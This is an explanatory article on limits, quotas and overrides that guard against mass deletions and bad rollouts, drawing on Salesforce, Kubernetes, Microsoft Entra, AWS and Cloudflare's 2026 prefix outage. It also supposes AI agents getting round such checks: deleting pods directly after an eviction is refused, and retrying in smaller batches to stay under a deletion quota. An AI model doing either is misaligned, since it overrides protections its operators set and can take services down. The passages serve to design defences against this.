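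Salesforce normally reviews a change and then releases it in stages. An engineer can skip both steps with an Emergency Break Fix, a procedure for urgent changes needed to prevent or repair a serious incident. Surfing Complexity's *Subverting the process* (2021) quotes the company's finding that no such incident was under way or imminent when an engineer used the procedure. Salesforce concluded that the engineer had "subverted the known policy" and took disciplinary action.

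The company also froze all DNS changes and removed the script. A freeze is a rate limit of zero, which is safe but can't last, and removing one script doesn't stop someone from applying another everywhere at once. More usefully, iTnews reports among the contributing causes that Salesforce lacked automation with safeguards for DNS changes and had too few guardrails to enforce its own process. These findings make the outage look much like Azure's, in which the software also did not enforce a sound written rule.

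Surfing Complexity criticizes Salesforce's account for giving no hint of why the engineer used the emergency procedure. Other engineers may have been doing the same, or this one may have been under unusual time pressure. If staff face consequences both for working slowly and for skipping a slow process, punishing one engineer leaves the next in the same position. A reader of the post added that staggering the change probably took more manual work, so the engineer may have thought a single global change was less error-prone. The reader suggested making the safer procedure the simpler one, which is roughly what Cloudflare later did with Snapstone.

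### Why limits need overrides, and why overrides are dangerous

A limit that nobody can override may prolong an outage. In 2014 Microsoft's engineers protected many Blob front ends by reversing the change everywhere within half an hour. If the deployment system had required the reversal to roll out in the same slow stages as a new change, more servers would have entered the loop.

Salesforce later ran into this problem with Edge, the worldwide service that receives much of its traffic. New copies of the software had staggered starts so that they wouldn't overwhelm the systems managing them. As a result, a global rollback took hours, and the company built an automated one that takes ten minutes. Staging can also delay unrelated work. Cloudflare's *Finding the grain of sand in a heap of Salt* describes a tool that sends settings to thousands of servers and stops when a change fails. Each stop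 blocks all other configuration changes made through the tool until a person finds the cause, and one of those changes could be an urgent repair.

If operators could quickly return to the previous settings, they could handle many emergencies without a general override. The previous settings have already worked in production, so they carry less risk than new ones. But they aren't always safe. In the DynamoDB outage of 2025, a delayed program applied an old plan that had since become harmful.

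A more basic problem is that an easy override returns the decision to the person whose mistake the limit is supposed to catch, and someone who has misjudged a change will probably misjudge the need for the limit too. The Azure engineer believed the risk was low, so if the tool had enforced the slices but offered a button to skip them, he or she might well have pressed it. Real urgency doesn't make a change safer. Cloudflare made its damaging change in December 2025 while rolling out a fix for a serious security vulnerability.

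In some emergencies, engineers need access to their tools rather than an exemption from limits. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so an outage of those products could lock out the engineers who have to repair them. Its emergency access, which it calls "break glass", used to be open to only a handful of people and covered few tools. The company has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people practised using them. Such practice partly addresses the risk that an emergency route will fail because staff seldom use it. A similar route could have helped Salesforce's specialists in 2021 without letting anyone skip the staged process.

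### Ways to restrict an override

A common restriction is to require a second person's consent, a form of the peer review that Amazon also uses. A colleague who asked which incident the Salesforce change was meant to fix might have stopped it. But the colleague must be available and have the authority to agree. ThousandEyes notes that during an outage of Azure's database service that lasted all day on a Saturday in September 2023, another team's approval process reportedly hindered the engineers making repairs. A company that relies on a second person therefore needs one on call at all hours, preferably on the team handling the incident.

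If an override has no expiry time, an operator might lift a limit for one repair and forget to restore it for months. An expiry time would not have helped in the Salesforce case, where a single change caused the damage. Expiry can also restore normal behaviour too early. If AWS's suspension of automatic failover in October 2025 had expired after one hour, the faulty removals could have started again. A warning before expiry, with a simple way to extend the override, would reduce that risk.

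Entering a reason for an override takes the operator perhaps a minute. The requirement stops few mistakes by itself, because an engineer who is confident in a change will readily justify it. But the recorded reasons later let the company see how often staff use the override and for what. Such a record could have answered the question Surfing Complexity raised about whether other Salesforce engineers were avoiding the normal process. Software can also check part of the reason, such as by requiring the number of an open incident. However, Salesforce's rule also allowed emergency changes to prevent an incident, and no database can confirm that something is about to go wrong. Discipline may also make the record less reliable, since people who expect punishment will write whatever reason is most likely to be accepted.

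In most emergencies, the best protection is to raise the limit instead of removing it. An emergency rollout could go to 1 percent of the servers for five minutes, to 10 percent for another five, and then to the rest, which delays full deployment by ten minutes. This would probably have contained both outages, because Azure's monitoring raised alerts within minutes and Salesforce's DNS servers failed as soon as they restarted. Salesforce's emergency procedure removed both the review and the staggered release. An urgent change may not be able to wait for an extensive review, but it can usually wait five minutes to see whether the first data centre still works.

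A raised limit still gives less protection than the normal one. A fault that takes an hour to appear would reach every server in the ten-minute rollout before anyone saw it. If a removal tool's limit is raised from five servers a minute to 50, a mistake can remove ten times as many servers in the same time, so the minimum-capacity floor should normally stay in force while the limit is raised.

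## Kubernetes: a minimum number of running copies and a rate limit on evictions

Kubernetes is open-source software, and its documentation gives the rules and default values for both a minimum-capacity floor and a rate limit, whereas AWS has not published the numbers behind its limits on removing capacity. Companies use Kubernetes to run many copies of a program across many machines. Each machine is called a node, and each running copy is called a pod. The nodes form a cluster, and a group of central programs called the control plane manages them. Kubernetes' *Considerations for large clusters* gives the maximum cluster size, as of version 1.36, as 5,000 nodes and 150,000 pods.

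Administrators routinely drain a node before repairing or upgrading it, ending its pods so that replacements start on other nodes. Automated tools also drain nodes to pack pods onto fewer machines. Whoever drains a node may know nothing about the applications on it, so Kubernetes lets each application's owner set a minimum number of running copies in advance.

### The disruption budget

Kubernetes calls this floor a PodDisruptionBudget. According to Kubernetes' *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application*, the owner identifies the application's pods by a label and sets one number, either the minimum that must stay available or the maximum that may be unavailable. Kubernetes counts the healthy pods, those whose status shows that they are ready for work. If H pods are healthy and the minimum is M, then H − M pods may be evicted at that moment, or none if H is below M.

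Suppose an application has seven healthy copies and a minimum of five, so it can lose two. An administrator drains a node that holds three of them, and the drain command asks the control plane to evict each one. The first eviction leaves six healthy copies and the second leaves five. The control plane refuses the third request with error code 429, and the drain command keeps retrying until it succeeds or reaches a time limit. Meanwhile, Kubernetes starts replacements. Once one is ready, six copies are healthy and the third eviction can go ahead. Two administrators who drain different nodes at the same time share one allowance.

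Because Kubernetes replaces evicted copies, the floor also limits the rate of evictions. If a replacement takes three minutes to become ready, Kubernetes can evict two of the original seven copies at the start, two more after three minutes, two after six and the last after nine. A faulty script that requested evictions all night would keep restarting copies at that pace, but it would not take the application below five copies.

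A drain can stall if the cluster has no room for replacement copies. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* gives the example of a three-node cluster running an application with three copies and a minimum of two. The administrator drains the first node and starts on the second, but the cluster then has no room for the next replacement, so the drain stops until someone adds a node.

A budget can't prevent a hardware failure. If a machine fails while only five of the seven copies are available, the application drops to four or fewer. The failure counts against the budget, so Kubernetes blocks further evictions until enough copies have recovered. An owner whose application needs five copies to carry its traffic should therefore set the minimum at six or more.

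The protection is also optional. If an application has no budget, the control plane allows every eviction request. If two budgets cover the same pod by mistake, the control plane rejects every request to evict that pod, which is inconvenient but safe.

### Percentages and rounding

Owners can set a percentage instead of a number, and Kubernetes rounds the result up to a whole copy. With seven copies, 50 percent is 3.5, which rounds up to four. If the owner requires at least 50 percent to be available, four copies must stay. If the owner instead allows at most 50 percent to be unavailable, four copies may be evicted and only three must stay. With a single copy, even a maximum of 30 percent unavailable rounds up to one, so Kubernetes will evict the only copy.

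Kubernetes calculates a percentage floor from the number of copies the owner intends to run, so the floor stays the same as copies are evicted but falls if someone lowers the intended number. For example, a script that cuts the intended number from 100 to 10 also cuts a 50 percent floor from 50 copies to 5.

A fixed minimum does not increase as the application grows. If an application grows from seven copies to 70 and the minimum is still five, it allows 65 evictions at once. Kubernetes therefore recommends setting a maximum number of unavailable copies instead, because a maximum of two allows two evictions at a time at either size.

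### A minimum equal to the total

If the owner of the seven copies sets the minimum at seven, the budget blocks every eviction. Draining a node that holds one of the copies will never finish, and the administrator can't upgrade or repair that node without bypassing the budget.

Some owners do this on purpose. For an application that can run only one copy, the Kubernetes documentation suggests setting the maximum unavailable to zero and agreeing with the administrator to talk before any maintenance. The owner deletes the budget when ready for the downtime and recreates it afterwards. The budget then works like an approval prompt that only the owner can answer. This is reasonable for one important database, but in a cluster with hundreds of applications, an urgent security upgrade could have to wait for the owner who is hardest to reach.

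Kubernetes' *KEP-4563* (2024), a proposal for a new eviction process, describes problems that disruption budgets cause in practice. The owner of a single-copy application has to choose between downtime during every drain and a budget that blocks maintenance. Applications that grow and shrink with demand have a similar problem, because one that can spare a copy when it has 20 at midday can't spare its only copy at night. Some administrators therefore ignore budgets, which can cause unnecessary disruption or data loss.

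The proposal adds a new kind of request, the EvictionRequest, and an early version appears in the reference for Kubernetes 1.37, released in August 2026. An application can name programs, called responders, that each get a turn to prepare before the pod ends. A responder might start a new copy on another node or move the pod's data. If it reports no progress for 20 minutes, the next one takes over. The last in line sends an ordinary eviction request, which a budget can still block. An owner who could move a single copy without downtime would have much less reason to set the maximum unavailable to zero.

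### Copies that are already unhealthy

Suppose a faulty release leaves three of the seven copies crashing and restarting. Only four are healthy, which is below the minimum of five. By default, Kubernetes then does not evict even the three broken copies, to give them the best chance of recovering. If they can't recover, they block the drain of every node they are on, although evicting them would not reduce the number of healthy copies.

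Kubernetes added a setting for this, AlwaysAllow, which became stable in version 1.31. It lets tools evict unhealthy copies regardless of the budget, while the four healthy ones stay protected. Kubernetes recommends the setting but does not make it the default. One drawback is that a drain may end a copy that is still starting, because it also counts as unhealthy.

False alarms are a bigger concern. If the copies fail their readiness checks whenever they lose contact with a shared database, a short database fault makes all seven look unhealthy at once. During that time, a drain could evict any of them under AlwaysAllow but none under the default. AlwaysAllow is more practical when the copies really are broken, but an owner whose readiness check depends on other services has good reason to keep the default.

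### Eviction and deletion

Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* likens an eviction to a "policy-controlled DELETE operation". The control plane checks the budget and deletes the pod only if the budget allows it. A request to delete the pod directly bypasses this check. In the first example, seven eviction requests in quick succession would remove two pods, while seven deletion requests would remove all seven.

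Kubernetes would at least replace those seven. Deleting the application's Deployment, the object that records how many copies should run, also bypasses the budget, but it removes all the copies and Kubernetes does not replace them. The budget does not limit gradual upgrades to a new version of the program either, but these have their own settings for how many copies may be down at a time.

The API checks the budget for eviction requests but not for deletion requests, so the budget doesn't protect an application from people or programs that delete its pods directly. There is a case for leaving deletion unrestricted, because owners must be able to shut down their own applications, and a floor on every deletion would need an override for that.

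### Scripts and agents with deletion rights

A script or an AI agent with permission to delete pods can bypass the disruption budget by deleting them directly instead of using the drain command, which checks the budget first. The script's author may never notice, since both commands remove the pod and usually work without problems.

An AI agent chooses its commands as it goes, so the outcome depends on what it does after a refusal. Suppose someone asks an agent to clear a node within the hour, and the control plane keeps refusing to evict the last pod. The official Kubernetes advice for stuck evictions is either to pause the operation and investigate the application, or to wait a while and then delete the pod directly. An agent that takes the second option is following that advice, but it may remove the copy that the budget was protecting. An engineer who has investigated the application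 may be right to delete the pod, but the control plane accepts the deletion whether or not anyone has investigated.

Kubernetes' permission system allows a stronger protection, which is to let the agent's account request evictions but not delete pods. The account must also lack the right to change the budget, to delete or shrink the Deployment, and to delete nodes. One component of the control plane marks unhealthy nodes and another removes the pods from them (Kubernetes, 2025), so an agent that could add such a mark could clear a node without deleting a pod itself.

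The new EvictionRequest complicates this division because a responder may delete a pod even when a budget would block its eviction. Kubernetes warns that permission to create an EvictionRequest implies permission to delete pods. The project's security reviewers considered this acceptable as long as administrators grant the permission only within a namespace, a named part of a cluster. But an administrator who assumes the new request is as safe as an ordinary eviction would give an agent more power than intended.

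Administrators can also write admission policies, which are rules the control plane checks before accepting a request. A policy could block every deletion that comes from an agent's account. Until recently, such policies existed only as objects inside Kubernetes, so a sufficiently privileged user could remove them, much as an owner can remove a lock in Azure. Kubernetes (2026) describes a feature, still in beta in version 1.37, that loads policies from files on the control plane's own disk. Requests through the API can't change those files, and the policies in them can block changes to the policies stored as objects. An agent that could write to that disk could still get around them.

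### The rate limit on evictions from failed nodes

Pods also need replacing when their node fails. Each node regularly sends the control plane a signal that it is working, and a program called the node controller checks these signals every five seconds. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, when a node becomes unreachable, the controller by default marks its condition as unknown, waits five minutes and then starts evicting its pods. These removals start automatically, as they did with AWS's load balancers in 2025, but Kubernetes' limits are public.

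Normally the controller evicts pods from no more than 0.1 nodes a second, or one node every ten seconds. Huawei Cloud's *What Should I Do If a Pod Fails to Be Evicted?* explains that the limit is a token bucket that counts nodes rather than pods. A node can hold up to 110 pods, so at the normal rate the controller could evict as many as 110 pods every ten seconds.

The rate changes when many nodes in one availability zone look unhealthy together:

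- If at least 55 percent of the zone's nodes are unhealthy, the rate falls to 0.01 nodes a second, or one every 100 seconds. In a cluster of 50 nodes or fewer, evictions stop instead.
- If every node in the zone is unhealthy but other zones still have healthy nodes, the controller goes back to the normal rate.
- If every node in every zone is unhealthy, it evicts nothing.

It is not entirely clear how the 50 nodes are counted. Kubernetes' description refers to the size of the cluster, whereas Huawei Cloud's *Secondary Node Eviction Rate* refers to the number of nodes in the zone. A cluster of 120 nodes spread evenly over three zones has 40 nodes in each zone, so evictions would be slow under the first reading but would stop under the second.

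The table shows how long the controller takes to empty 100 unhealthy nodes after the five-minute wait, if none of them recovers.

| Situation | Nodes evicted per second | Time to empty 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of the zone's 300 nodes are unhealthy | 0.1 | 16 minutes 40 seconds |
| 100 of the zone's 150 nodes are unhealthy | 0.01 | 2 hours 46 minutes 40 seconds |
| All of the zone's 100 nodes are unhealthy, other zones are working | 0.1 | 16 minutes 40 seconds |
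| Every node in every zone is unhealthy | 0 | Never |

These limits apply only to the node controller. They do nothing to slow a person or an agent who deletes pods or nodes directly.

### Why more failures lead to slower evictions

The controller evicts pods more slowly when many nodes look unhealthy because it can't tell directly whether a machine has died, only that its signals are missing. If 100 nodes out of 150 stop reporting together, they probably share a cause, as with Amazon's health checks, and a broken network link to the control plane is more likely than 100 dead machines. The pods on those nodes may still be serving users. When every node in the cluster looks unhealthy, Kubernetes explicitly assumes a connection problem, so the controller evicts nothing.

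Suppose a network fault cuts off 100 of a zone's 150 nodes from the controller for 20 minutes. After the five-minute wait, the controller has 15 minutes to evict pods that are working normally. At the slow rate it reaches nine nodes in that time, and at the normal rate it would reach 90. If the nodes really are dead, the slow rate means that pods on the last node wait almost three hours for replacements instead of 17 minutes. An application with copies elsewhere can probably cope with that delay, but one whose copies were all on dead nodes stays down until the controller reaches one of those nodes or an engineer steps in.

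There is a reason to evict pods slowly even when their nodes are dead. Huawei Cloud's *Node Eviction Rate* warns that a high rate can overload the cluster, and that if too many pods are evicted at once, the cluster lacks room for them and recovery takes longer. When two thirds of a zone's nodes have failed, the remaining nodes are unlikely to have space for all the pods.

The exception for a whole zone exists because operators spread their nodes over several zones so that the others can take over when one fails, and a slow rate would defeat that purpose. But the exception makes the eviction rate rise tenfold when the last healthy node in a zone fails. In a zone of 100 nodes, the controller needs 2 hours and 45 minutes to empty 99 unhealthy nodes, but less than 17 minutes to empty all 100 if the last one fails too. The controller cannot distinguish a network fault that cuts off an entire zone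 from a power failure there, so it also uses the fast rate for a false alarm that covers every node in the zone.

The halt also comes late. If two out of three zones stop responding, the controller evicts the pods from both at the normal rate, and all those pods have to fit in the third. AWS's automatic traffic shift has a stricter limit, since it will move traffic out of one zone but not a second.

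A false alarm can also start inside the control plane. The node controller works from a local copy of the cluster's records, which is usually up to date within milliseconds but can fall minutes behind under heavy load. If the copy is out of date, the controller could conclude that a healthy node has stopped sending signals. According to Kubernetes, the controller in version 1.37 reads the live record before making a disruptive decision and, if its copy is out of date, waits for it to catch up. *KEP-5647*, the Kubernetes proposal behind the change, compares this to breaking a circuit. The check does not help when the network has cut a node off, because the live record then shows no recent signal either.

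## Deletion quotas: Microsoft's directory threshold and Cloudflare's 2026 outage

A Kubernetes disruption budget suits an application that needs a known number of copies. But a company with 2,000 user accounts may rightly have 1,900 next month, and nobody can say in advance which total would be too low. For objects like accounts, limiting how many one run may delete is easier than setting a minimum.

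### Microsoft's threshold for directory deletions

Many companies keep a directory of their staff, groups and computers on their own servers and use a program called Entra Connect Sync to copy it to Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory. The copy lets staff log in to email and other online services. When an account disappears from the company's own directory, the program deletes the cloud account too.

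Mass deletions can happen without anyone issuing a delete command. Administrators select which organisational units (folders of accounts) the program copies to the cloud, and it deletes the cloud copy of anything no longer in a selected unit. According to Microsoft, this commonly happens when someone unselects a whole folder, moves or deletes everything in it, or renames it. Renaming is the easiest to get wrong because the accounts all still exist, but the program may delete their cloud copies unless the administrator selects the folder again under its new name. Counting the resulting deletions reveals the problem, which a check on the command itself would miss because renaming a folder looks harmless.

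The program counts the pending deletions in each run before carrying any out. By default, if there are more than 500, it deletes none of them, so the limit does not stop a mistake that affects 500 accounts or fewer. The limit is on from installation, and Microsoft still gave 500 as the default in June 2026.

Microsoft then emails the administrator that the export stopped because it reached the threshold. An alert also appears in Microsoft's monitoring portal, and a warning in the server's event log gives the number of pending deletions and the current threshold. Microsoft's examples leave it unclear whether the program also holds back other changes. In the sample email, no objects were exported at all, but in the sample log entry, the program suppresses only the deletions. If the email is accurate, new accounts have to wait too, and a new employee could be unable to log in until someone deals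 with the deletions.

The deletions stay blocked until an administrator acts. Wesselius (2016), in *Deletion threshold in Office 365 or Azure AD Connect*, describes trying to remove more than 600 accounts from the cloud by unselecting the folders that held them. Nothing happened, even after a forced synchronisation, a full synchronisation and a server restart. Wesselius eventually noticed a status message about the threshold while clicking through the management program. The limit had worked as intended, but to an administrator who hadn't seen the message, the tool looked broken. They might then start deleting accounts by hand, which the threshold doesn't cover.

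Because the program counts the pending deletions before it makes any, repeated runs don't let a large mistake through in batches. The same 600 deletions are still pending on the next run, and the program stops again. A program that deleted the first 500 and then stopped would delete the other 100 on its second run.

Microsoft's *How to prevent accidental deletions* explains that synchronisation runs every 30 minutes, so the threshold in effect limits deletions per half hour. A gradual fault that removed 400 accounts every half hour would never reach the threshold, and would delete 19,200 accounts in a day.

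### Letting the deletions through

To review a blocked run, an administrator searches for pending deletions in the management program, which lists each object with its details. Microsoft also describes a way to check them in a spreadsheet. If the deletions are a mistake, the administrator corrects the cause, for example by selecting the renamed folder again, and runs a full synchronisation.

If the deletions are correct, an administrator with one of two senior roles disables the threshold with a command, exports the changes, and restores the threshold with another command. Microsoft warns that the deletions may be permanent and warns against leaving the threshold disabled.

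This override is broader than necessary. While the threshold is off, the program carries out every pending deletion, including any that arrived after the administrator checked the list. The override also has no expiry time, so it lasts until someone runs the last command.

The same commands allow a narrower override. An administrator who has checked 612 deletions can raise the threshold to 612 for that run and lower it to 500 afterwards. If a colleague's mistake adds another deletion in the meantime, the program stops again. If the administrator forgets to lower the threshold, it stays slightly too high, which is much better than having none. Microsoft similarly advises organisations that often delete many accounts to raise the limit permanently instead of disabling it.

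Microsoft's newer tool, Cloud Sync, lets administrators override the threshold without switching the protection off, so they can't forget to switch it back on. Microsoft's *Accidental delete prevention* describes how the tool quarantines the synchronisation job when it reaches the threshold and emails an address that the administrator has chosen. The log lists the staged deletions. The administrator can then choose "Allow deletes" and confirm, which deletes the objects that triggered the threshold, or fix the cause and restart the synchronisation. However, the administrator can accept the list in two clicks without reading it, which makes this step much like an approval prompt.

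When companies use Cloud Sync's threshold for groups, it stops the deletion of a group but not of the group's members. Microsoft tells administrators to protect the members with a threshold on user accounts.

### One number for organisations of every size

The default of 500 gives very different protection depending on the size of the directory.

| Objects in the directory | Share that one run can delete |
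|---|---|
| 300 | 100 percent |
| 1,000 | 50 percent |
| 11,000 | 4.5 percent |
| 100,000 | 0.5 percent |

The default threshold of 500 deletions doesn't protect a company with 300 accounts, because a mistake can delete every account without reaching it. In a directory of 100,000, the default stops most large mistakes, but it also stops routine work such as closing a branch office. Routine work can exceed the threshold in a medium-sized directory too. A post on the blog of Kloud, a consultancy, describes a synchronisation of about 11,000 objects, many of them entries for servers and workstations that didn't need to be in the cloud. To clean up, the author removed about half of the folders selected for synchronisation, and the threshold blocked the deletions.

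Microsoft tells customers to set a threshold that fits their organisation. The tool blocks large organisations' work until they do, but a small company gets no such reminder and may learn that its threshold was too high only after losing every account. Small companies are also less likely to have a specialist who would have checked the setting.

One way to choose a value is to find the largest number of deletions in any ordinary half hour of the past year and set the threshold a little above it. If the company with 300 accounts has never deleted more than five at a time, a threshold of 15 would rarely block its routine deletions. This works less well for an organisation with rare but very large deletions. A university that deletes the accounts of 6,000 graduates every summer shouldn't keep its threshold at 6,000 all year. It could keep the default and use an override once a year, or delete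 the accounts in 12 batches of 500, which would take about six hours.

Someone can easily get around a per-run limit by splitting the work into batches. If a script or an AI agent was refused and tried again with smaller batches, it could delete the same 6,000 accounts without exceeding the threshold. A second limit on deletions per day would catch this, but administrators would have to set another number.

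A percentage limit would adjust to the size of the directory, but it can be too low for small ones. In a company of 40 people, a limit of 5 percent allows two deletions, so the program would stop if three people left together. An organisation could instead allow 15 deletions or 1 percent of the directory, whichever is greater. The limit would then be 15 for a directory of 300 and 1,000 for one of 100,000.

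A limit on the number of objects deleted does not reflect their importance. Deleting 501 disused workstation entries triggers Microsoft's default threshold, but deleting the accounts of the only three people who can administer the directory does not. Such accounts need separate protection, such as a lock on each one.

### Amazon's limits on terminating servers

The token bucket for terminating EC2 servers holds 1,000 tokens and refills at 20 a second. In May 2026, AWS gave the same figures in the documentation for its Chinese regions. This limit might look like a quota on mass deletion.

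If a faulty script starts terminating all 5,000 of a customer's servers in one region, it can terminate the first 1,000 immediately and the other 4,000 at 20 a second, so the last server is gone after 200 seconds. Few companies could notice the problem, find the script and stop it in that time.

AWS also limits the number of termination requests, with a bucket of 100 that refills at five a second. How long this gives the customer to react depends on how many servers the script names in each request. The limit barely slows a script that names many. If the script sends one request per server, the first 100 go at once and the other 4,900 take 16 minutes and 20 seconds.

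The limits apply separately to each account in each region. If the customer had spread the 5,000 servers evenly over five regions, a script could terminate all 1,000 in each region at once, and the limit would not delay it. Spreading servers over several regions protects against the failure of one region, but it also multiplies the number of servers that a mistake can remove immediately.

Replacing the servers takes much longer because the bucket for launches, which also holds 1,000 tokens, refills at only two a second. Launching 5,000 replacements takes at least 33 minutes and 20 seconds, ten times as long as terminating the original servers. A customer worried about mistakes would want termination to be slower than launching, since terminating a server by mistake may take a service down, while launching an unwanted one costs a little money.

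AWS sets these limits for performance and fair use, which helps explain the figures. Starting a server presumably takes AWS more work than terminating one, so AWS can accept terminations faster. Whether a server can be restarted doesn't affect the load, and AWS sets the same limits for terminating a server as for stopping one, which the customer can reverse by starting it again.

The limit would have to be much lower to protect the customer. If the customer with 5,000 servers can tolerate losing 500 and can stop a faulty script within 20 minutes, a burst of 100 and a rate of 20 a minute would keep the loss to 500 under the loss formula b + r·t (100 + 20 × 20). AWS allows 1,200 a minute, which is 60 times that rate.

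AWS can't set one termination limit for all its customers, because a rate that is safe for a company with 5,000 servers would let a company with 50 lose everything at once. AWS tells customers how to request higher limits, and advises asking for no more than three times the existing limit at a time, but it doesn't describe a way to request lower ones. Customers who want slower terminations have to build the limit into their own tools, where other programs can bypass it.

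### The Cloudflare outage of 20 February 2026

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own internet addresses, in blocks called prefixes, instead of using Cloudflare's. Cloudflare advertises each prefix to other networks, which then send Cloudflare the traffic for those addresses. If Cloudflare withdraws a prefix, other networks no longer have a route through Cloudflare to those addresses, and visitors to the customer's website get errors or wait until the connection times out.

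Customers regularly ask Cloudflare to remove a prefix, and its staff used to do this by hand. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, call such manual work risky because staff do it close to the live systems. Cloudflare wanted to automate it as part of Code Orange: Fail Small, its programme to make configuration changes safer. Engineers wrote a clean-up job that would regularly query for the prefixes marked for deletion and delete them.

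The job's request included the pending_delete filter without a value. The server applied the filter only when it had a value, so it returned every customer prefix. The job treated the whole list as prefixes to delete. The bug at Google that sent a whole content delivery network for disk erasure was the same kind of mistake.

The faulty code had been in Cloudflare's code base since 5 February. Cloudflare finished releasing it at 17:46 UTC on 20 February, and the job started deleting at 17:56. Staff became involved at 18:13 because of errors on the website of 1.1.1.1, the company's public DNS service. They declared an incident at 18:18 and called the responsible team at 18:21. Cloudflare (2026) first reported a problem in its public status notices at 18:45, and an engineer found the job and stopped it at 18:46.

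In those 50 minutes the job withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes, or roughly a quarter. From 19:19, customers could restore many of the prefixes themselves through Cloudflare's dashboard, and at around 20:20 Cloudflare restored about 800. The other 300 or so took longer because the outage had also removed the settings that connect them to Cloudflare's products. Engineers had to send a new configuration to every machine on the network's edge, and they finished at 23:03. Cloudflare says the outage lasted six hours and seven minutes, but its timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is five hours and seven minutes.

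Cloudflare had missed the fault in several checks before the release. Its engineers had reviewed the code and successfully tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a prefix, but they had not tested the job running without a customer's input. The test environment was meant to resemble the live one closely, but its data wasn't good enough to show the problem.

The job was part of an effort to make changes safer, but it removed an undocumented protection. An employee who handles removal requests by hand can delete the wrong prefix, but would need many hours to delete 1,100 and would probably wonder why the list had 4,306 entries. Automation prevents many small slips, but an automated job needs an explicit limit to replace the one set by human speed.

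Cloudflare was already working on introducing changes to customers' addresses in stages and adding better checks, but it released the clean-up job before that work was ready. Any change to the address database still took effect across the whole network immediately. Only the gradual pace of the deletions protected the remaining customers.

### Where a quota would have stopped the job

The job withdrew 1,100 prefixes in 50 minutes, an average of 22 a minute. Cloudflare hasn't published exact per-minute counts, so the figures below are estimates that assume a steady rate.

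| Time (UTC) | Event | Estimated prefixes withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 17:56 | The job starts deleting | 0 |
| 17:58 | A quota of 50 would stop the job | 50 |
| 18:13 | Cloudflare's staff become involved | 374 |
| 18:18 | They declare an incident | 484 |
| 18:21 | They call the responsible team | 550 |
| 18:46 | An engineer stops the job | 1,100 |

About two thirds of the loss came after people had started to investigate. They first saw errors on one website and took 33 minutes to trace them to a clean-up job. If nobody had found the job, it would have gone through all 4,306 prefixes in about three and a quarter hours.

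A quota of 50 deletions per run would have stopped the job after about two minutes and 16 seconds, long before anyone noticed a problem, and reduced the loss by more than 95 percent. A quota that counted the whole list before starting, as Microsoft's does, would have blocked the run and deleted nothing, even at Microsoft's default of 500, because the list had 4,306 entries. A quota of 500 that counted deletions one by one would have stopped the job only at about 18:19.

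The quota of 50 is only an illustration. Cloudflare hasn't said how many prefixes a normal run would delete, and if the usual number is two or three, a quota of ten would be better. Deleting 50 prefixes could still take several customers completely offline if those were all the prefixes they had.

Once the job reaches its quota, it has to stay switched off until a person has looked at it. Cloudflare's job ran regularly, though the company hasn't said how often. If it had run every five minutes with a fresh quota of 50 each time, it would have started ten runs before 18:46 and deleted 500 prefixes.

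A minimum-capacity floor would be a poor substitute. A rule that at least 80 percent of all prefixes must stay advertised would have stopped the job after 861 withdrawals, at about 18:35. Each prefix belongs to a particular customer, so the ones still advertised can't restore a website whose own prefix has been withdrawn.

Cloudflare could also have had the job check, just before each deletion, that the prefix was marked for deletion. This would have prevented the outage entirely, because the check would have failed on the first unmarked prefix. But it wouldn't have helped if another program had marked the wrong prefixes. A quota works even when the wrong prefixes are marked, because it depends only on the number of deletions.

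The 300 prefixes that lost their settings had the longest outages. If Cloudflare had delayed the final deletion of those settings, engineers could have restored them sooner. The job could also withdraw a prefix, then wait a day for complaints before deleting its settings.

AWS, like Cloudflare, lets customers bring their own addresses, but it limits how quickly they can withdraw them. Its token bucket for withdrawing address ranges holds one token and refills at one every ten seconds. At that rate, Cloudflare's job would have withdrawn about 300 prefixes in 50 minutes and only about 100 by 18:13. A limit meant to protect the provider can therefore protect customers by accident. But AWS applies the limit to each customer's account, and Cloudflare's job was an internal program working on the prefixes of all its customers. AWS also limits the advertising of addresses to the same rate, so restoring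 300 prefixes would take another 50 minutes.

### The circuit breaker Cloudflare proposed

After the outage, Cloudflare said it would monitor for changes that happen "too fast or too broadly", such as rapid withdrawals or deletions of prefixes, and stop them from spreading. Tuber and Trumic call this a type of circuit breaker.

The circuit breaker depends on another planned change. At the time of the outage, Cloudflare kept customers' settings in the same database that controlled the live network, so deleting a prefix's record took the prefix offline. Under the new design, Cloudflare would regularly save a snapshot of the database and release it to the network gradually, like new software. If the circuit breaker tripped, it would stop the release of further snapshots. A faulty job could still damage the database, but the network would continue to use the last good snapshot and customers'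 websites would stay online. Engineers could also quickly return one customer or all of them to an earlier snapshot.

Customers' own changes to their addresses would not take effect while the releases are stopped. Cloudflare accepts this delay because traffic would keep flowing while engineers repair the database. The delay could still hurt a customer who had nothing to do with the fault that tripped the breaker but urgently needs to change where its traffic goes.

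False alarms would cause the same delay, so the threshold matters, and Cloudflare hasn't published one. A large customer leaving Cloudflare might correctly withdraw hundreds of prefixes in a few minutes. A breaker that counted withdrawals across the whole network couldn't easily distinguish this from a runaway job. Counting affected customers as well would help, because a departure affects only one customer, while the February job affected many.

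Cloudflare also wanted the breaker to respond to whether customers' services are working. This could catch a harmful change that affects too few prefixes to reach a limit on speed or breadth. However, this signal would come later than a count, because some services have to fail before monitoring can detect the problem.

Cloudflare also planned to tighten the format of requests to the address database, so that software could recognise a filter without a proper value as an error. That would deal with the February bug directly, leaving the breaker to catch mistakes that nobody has thought of yet.

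It isn't publicly clear whether Cloudflare has built the breaker. The company announced in *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, that it had completed the programme. *Code Orange* says the work would have avoided the two global outages of November and December 2025, but it doesn't mention the February outage, customer prefixes or a circuit breaker.

Some of the completed work may serve the same purpose. Snapstone, Cloudflare's new system for releasing settings gradually, can handle any configuration that a team defines, so the company could use it for customer addresses. Cloudflare says most of its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, but it doesn't list the exceptions.

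Even if Snapstone does handle prefixes, its health checks might not detect that too many are disappearing. When Cloudflare withdraws a prefix, visitors' requests stop arriving, so the servers can look healthy while handling less traffic. A health check would have to detect missing traffic as well as errors, whereas a breaker that counts withdrawals doesn't need to measure either.

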